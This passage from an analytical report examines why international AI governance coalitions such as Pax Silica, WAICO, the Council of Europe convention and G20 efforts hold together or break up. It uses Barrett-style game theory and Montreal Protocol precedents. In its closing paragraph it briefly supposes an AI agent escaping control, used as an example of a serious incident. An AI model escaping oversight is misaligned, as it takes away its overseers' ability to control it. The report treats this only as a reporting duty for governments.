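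Ratification has also been slow. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, none had ratified it. Such delays are common, but in the same period OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new generations of models. Until a signatory ratifies, it has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join.

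Even if it entered into force, the convention would bind governments, and each would decide how much of it to impose on its companies. The binding rules that frontier developers face in 2026 come from other sources, mainly the EU, California and China, which each wrote their own.

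## Why coalitions hold together or break up

A state can leave any of these agreements, or stay in and ignore it, so a coalition lasts only while its members prefer it to the alternatives. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied this problem in environmental treaties, calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. AI safety resembles pollution control in that a state's caution also protects states that take no precautions.

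### Ten states, three members

Suppose ten equal states could each adopt strict controls on frontier AI. A state that complies gives up 1 unit of benefit and provides 0.4 units to every state, including itself. A state that complied alone would lose 0.6 units overall, so none would comply alone. If all ten complied, each would gain 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3 units.

Now suppose some of them form a coalition whose members comply only if complying leaves them better off as a group. Two members would each get 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, so they would not comply. Three would each get 0.2.

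| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | Stays |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Leaves |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Leaves |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop complying and the leaver gets nothing. If one of four leaves, the other three carry on, so the leaver saves 1, loses 0.4 and gains 0.6 overall. The same is true of every larger coalition, so only the coalition of three is stable. The ten states together gain 9 instead of the possible 30, and each of the seven outsiders gains six times as much as a member.

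Nine members could threaten to stop complying if the tenth left. The tenth would stay if it believed them, but the threat is hard to believe because each of the nine would give up a gain of 2.6 by carrying it out.

Barrett also found that large coalitions tend to form when there is little to gain. If each state's compliance gave every state 0.15 instead of 0.4, the stable coalition would have seven members, but each member would gain only 0.05. Under full cooperation, each state would gain only 0.5.

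A club good, which is a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, such as access to a market, can change this result. If the club good is worth 0.7 to each member, a state would save 1 but lose 1.1 by leaving, so it stays. Any club good worth more than 0.6 to each member makes full membership stable. William Nordhaus, another American economist, applied the idea to climate policy in 2015 and found in simulations that fairly small tariffs on outsiders could sustain a large coalition.

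The value of a club often depends on who else is in it. If each member gets a benefit of 0.08 for every other member, a state in a club of ten gets 0.72 and stays, but a state in a club of eight gets 0.56 and leaves. Coalitions of three and ten are then both stable, so a club of this kind may have to start large or remain small.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Every UN member eventually joined.

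Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and to refuse some of their products that contained CFCs. The treaty came into force only once at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not risk paying for cuts that few others made. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a meeting in 1990 agreed on a fund to help them pay. China and India, which had held back until then, joined in 1991 and 1992.

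The threat to trade and the promise of money therefore probably brought in states that would otherwise have stayed out. They explain less about why the United States took part. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In terms of the ten-state example, the United States gained far more from complying than it spent, so it had no reason to free-ride. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable estimate for restraint in frontier AI.

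### What makes a coalition last

Overlapping interests are the most obvious condition for a coalition to hold together. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas tested this in 2019 with data on 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when others had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. These findings are correlations, and most of the data come from before the recent run of American exits, but they support Barrett's view that states leave when membership no longer suits them.

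Coalition members' interests need to overlap only on the issue they are cooperating on. India and Pakistan kept a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers through several wars after 1960. India suspended it in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir, so even a strong common interest does not guarantee that cooperation will last.

The second condition is that a coalition reserves some benefits for its members. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence for this, and Brexit is the main evidence against it. Britain left the European Union in 2020, even though this meant losing privileged access to its largest market, because a majority of voters cared more about other things, such as control of immigration and laws. The benefits have to be worth enough to the people who decide, and economists may misjudge what those people value.

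Coalitions also do better if members detect cheating early, although they can survive some delay. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when reported production was close to zero. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, emissions fell, and no state left the Montreal Protocol. The cheating did limited harm to the ozone layer in the six years before it was reported, but secret work on frontier AI could decide a race in that time.

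OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, shows that a coalition can last without much compliance. Jeff Colgan found that its members together exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. He thinks they stayed because membership brought prestige. In 2018, Julia Gray found that about half of international economic organisations were working, a tenth were dead, and 38% were what she called zombies, which continued to exist without making much progress towards their goals. The survival of an AI coalition would therefore be weak evidence that it had made anyone safer.

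For a country to stay in an agreement, domestic support has to outlast the government that signed it. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, and in 2022 it approved an amendment on related gases by 69 to 27. The Paris climate agreement never went to the Senate, and the United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The Senate had not approved the Iran nuclear agreement either, and the United States left it after a change of government. A coalition can survive losing a powerful member if most of its work can continue without that member. This is how UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has survived repeated American departures, but limits on frontier AI could not continue without the United States.

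Members also need room to revise the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratification, though members normally agree by consensus. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFCs, and they later went further, ending production in rich countries by 1996. The whaling convention also has flexible rules, but using them split its members. In 1982 a majority voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway objected, as the rules allowed, and continued to hunt, and Japan left in 2019. Revision seems to help when members still share a goal and learn more about how to reach it, but it can drive out a member that never wanted the new goal. A coalition that began by sharing AI safety tests might therefore lose members if it voted to limit capabilities.

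### Do shared values help?

Shared values are hard to separate from shared interests, since democracies often trade with each other and face the same threats. Research on military alliances is divided on whether democracies are more reliable allies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that they are less reliable, because public opinion shifts and governments follow it. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in 2009 that autocracies were more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relied on different groups for support, but that such changes had no clear effect in democracies.

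The history of CoCom, a Cold War export control group, suggests that a common threat can explain much of the cooperation that people attribute to shared values. Its members, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries from 1949. They dissolved the group in 1994, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, although they were still democracies. Shared values had not prevented cheating either. In the 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could help it make quieter submarine propellers.

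In June 2026, European organisations lost access to an American AI model for almost three weeks, despite decades of alliance with the United States. On 2 June, the American company Anthropic had given European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, reports that the stated reason proved overstated and that the US government lifted the order on 1 July.

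Signatories have been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's convention (2024), even though its preamble refers to cooperation with states that share the values of the Council's members. The United States and China share few political values, yet they agreed in September 2026 to establish an incident channel. Whether states cooperate at all seems to depend on their interests, though shared values may affect how much they then reveal to each other.

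### Like-minded states or rivals

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 for starting with the states that want deep cooperation and admitting others later. The first members can agree on demanding rules, which newcomers then have to accept. If everyone joins at the start, the least willing states can weaken the rules. As described earlier, democracies have the further advantage that critics at home can hold them to their promises.

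Rivalry between members can stall a coalition that decides by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states including Russia, works this way to coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, disputes with Moscow made it hard to update the control lists, so several members adopted matching controls on chips and quantum computers on their own.

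The case for including rivals is that a coalition without the United States or China may not restrain anyone who matters. Exclusion can also make a rival more suspicious. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA.

Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the supposed trade-off between having many members and having demanding rules can disappear if members can adopt different policies. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave poorer countries a later timetable. For AI, a group of democracies could share confidential test results among themselves while every developer's home state, including China, accepted a narrower duty to report serious incidents. This seems better than choosing one kind of coalition for every purpose, although China would still have to agree to the narrower duty.

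### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI requires. It began in December 2025 with a handful of partners, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it well placed to coordinate policy.

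On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces a State Department note that lists five proposed working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience.

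The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) counts 35 countries that had signed an earlier statement on the opportunities of AI. Fewer signed in November, which fits the idea that states hesitate when a text goes further, but the signing took place at a retreat for founders, so some may not have been asked yet. A News reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, still counted the United States and nine partners.

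Members of Pax Silica share an interest in not depending on a supplier that might cut them off, and many have China in mind. The State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. But in remarks on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, Helberg presented it as part of an effort to win the AI race and make American systems "the global default". A member that trades heavily with China may want secure supplies without sharing those aims.

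The club good is access to American technology and trusted suppliers, but Washington can withdraw it, so its value to members depends as much on the leader's reliability as on the size of the benefit. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and four days later the new American chip rule began to restrict exports there. Suppose membership would be worth 0.8 in the ten-state example, but members see a 30% chance that the leader will withhold the benefit. Its expected value is then 0.56, just below the 0.6 needed to keep them in.

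Pax Silica also deals with only part of AI safety. Stopping the theft of AI technology could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but members would still need a way to find out whether their own companies' models were safe. The declaration has no legal force and depends on an administration whose successor may have other priorities, so the working groups will have to become useful to officials and companies within a few years if the coalition is to last.

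### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders and reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. *Waico* (The Business Times) notes that none of the first 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU.

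Membership has grown since. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reports 38 founding members by November. China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month.

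Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is backed by a treaty, so leaving it may be more awkward. The benefits to its members are less clear. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and trustworthy AI and wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's goals. Access is probably the main attraction. At the first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

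China may find it hard to reserve that benefit for members, because several of its leading developers publish models that non-members can also download and use. It could more easily limit computing power, training and finance to members, but each new member would cost it money. If China supplies these generously, WAICO could last even if it does little for safety. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and some members welcomed the idea. But a government that joins for cheap computing may object if WAICO later attaches strict safety conditions to it.

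### The UN and the G20

The United Nations has taken the opposite approach to membership, since every state already belongs. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the scientific panel. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A study by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, argues that the dialogue and the panel should form the centre of a global system, and that export controls and zero-sum thinking make countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

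The UN bodies will probably survive because they require little of their members. They also offer almost nothing that members could withhold from outsiders, since the scientific panel's findings are public. This openness suits a scientific body, whose work is most useful if the US and Chinese governments both read it, but it weakens enforcement because a government that ignores the findings loses nothing.

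The G20 has fewer members and includes both leading AI powers. The United States is due to host its leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 1 September, before a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, that the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

The administration's main reason is that regulation could slow the technology down, as Vance also argued in Paris. NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* lists limiting regulatory burdens as one of the three themes of the administration's G20 year. There is a reasonable case for some of this, because governments still disagree about what to measure, and a body set up too early could fix the wrong rules in place. An international overseer would also give rivals a say over American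 companies. The United States seems to object only to new institutions that could restrain its developers or that it does not lead, since it proposed five working groups for Pax Silica ten weeks later.

Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Stan also notes that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 on financial risks, had just called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board is broadly the kind of international body that Washington does not want for AI. The Call for Control, which leaders signed three weeks later, asked UN members to explore a new institution, so its signatories disagreed with the American position.

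The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can keep an oversight body out of a joint text, and other members can refuse to endorse a promise never to create one. Neither outcome would stop governments from acting elsewhere, because G20 texts are not binding. Stan argues that these texts still matter because national governments cite them when they act at home.

The United States has also shown how a host can change a coalition by excluding a member. It boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, as *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos, 2025) recounts, and then did not invite South Africa to its own summit in Miami. *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) warns that this could set a precedent for exclusion, but suggests that Britain's presidency in 2027 might restore continuity. Participation is also a club good, and members will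 value it less if each year's host can take it away.

### Middle powers that pool resources

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers build frontier AI together. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They argue that other states must either depend on foreign models or be weaker without them. Members of a partnership would share computing, data and researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

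The computer cluster behind a leading model is projected to cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, which is a reason to share the expense. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2.1 billion for the 2028 cluster, while five would each pay $4.1 billion. Guaranteed access to the finished model would be a strong club good, because the partners could deny it to anyone who left. But each departure before the model was ready would raise the bill for the rest, which might lead others to leave.

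Abecassis and colleagues cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. Both survived departures. The British government left the Airbus project in 1969 and Britain returned ten years later, while Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The Eurofighter is a less happy precedent, since France left in 1985, largely over who would lead the design, and built its own aircraft. An AI partnership would have similar quarrels about where to put the data centres and which countries' companies should benefit.

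Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the plan, concede some of its limits. Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity, and nobody has shown that the newest methods for training one model across many sites work at the largest scale. They also say that a partnership would let members make choices they now leave to companies, but would not favour safety by default.

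A joint project might even speed up the race. Using the model described earlier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more developers increases the risk. The partnership would be a new competitor, and its members would want results for their money. Supporters can answer that a public developer has weaker commercial reasons to cut corners, and that the United States or China would find it harder to ignore a group with its own model in negotiations. Both arguments are plausible but untested. A cheaper first step would be to pool evaluators and evidence about incidents, which would give members more influence over safety without creating another frontier model.

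### When groups compete

The memberships already overlap. The table uses the Paris list of 10 November, the San Francisco list of 15 November, and WAICO's first 29 signatories.

| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands, Finland | Yes | No | Yes | No |
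| Canada | Observer | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |

Overlapping membership is harmless, and often useful, when groups do different jobs. Britain and Japan promised in Paris to work on a common way to evaluate models and in San Francisco to protect supply chains. They can keep both promises and could tell each group what the other is doing. Kazakhstan can likewise accept investment from both sides as long as neither makes it choose.

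A state may leave a coalition when it has to choose between that coalition and another, or when a weaker set of rules brings the same benefits. Take the ten-state example again, with a club good worth 0.8. Every state stays, because leaving gains it only 0.6. Now suppose a second club offers a benefit worth 0.5 and requires no safety measures. If states can belong to both, they have no reason to leave the first. If they must choose, a state that switches gains 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and loses 0.8, so the strict club loses its members even though its benefit is larger.

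The shipping industry has had this problem for decades. Owners can register ships in countries such as Panama or Liberia, and some once did so partly to avoid strict inspections. In 1982 a group of European states agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports regardless of flag. They can detain unsafe ships, and they inspect ships from poorly rated registries more often. Liberia's registry now has a good rating, so weak rules do not always prevail when states with stricter rules control ports that shipowners need.

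The EU's market is the closest equivalent to such a harbour for AI, but it gives the EU no power over models that foreign companies use only internally. Governments could make evasion harder by using the same definition of a serious incident in every group they join. A British official who learned of an escaped AI agent would then have the same duty to report it under the Paris framework, in a Pax Silica working group or under a future UN scheme, and no government could avoid that duty by choosing the forum with the narrowest definition.
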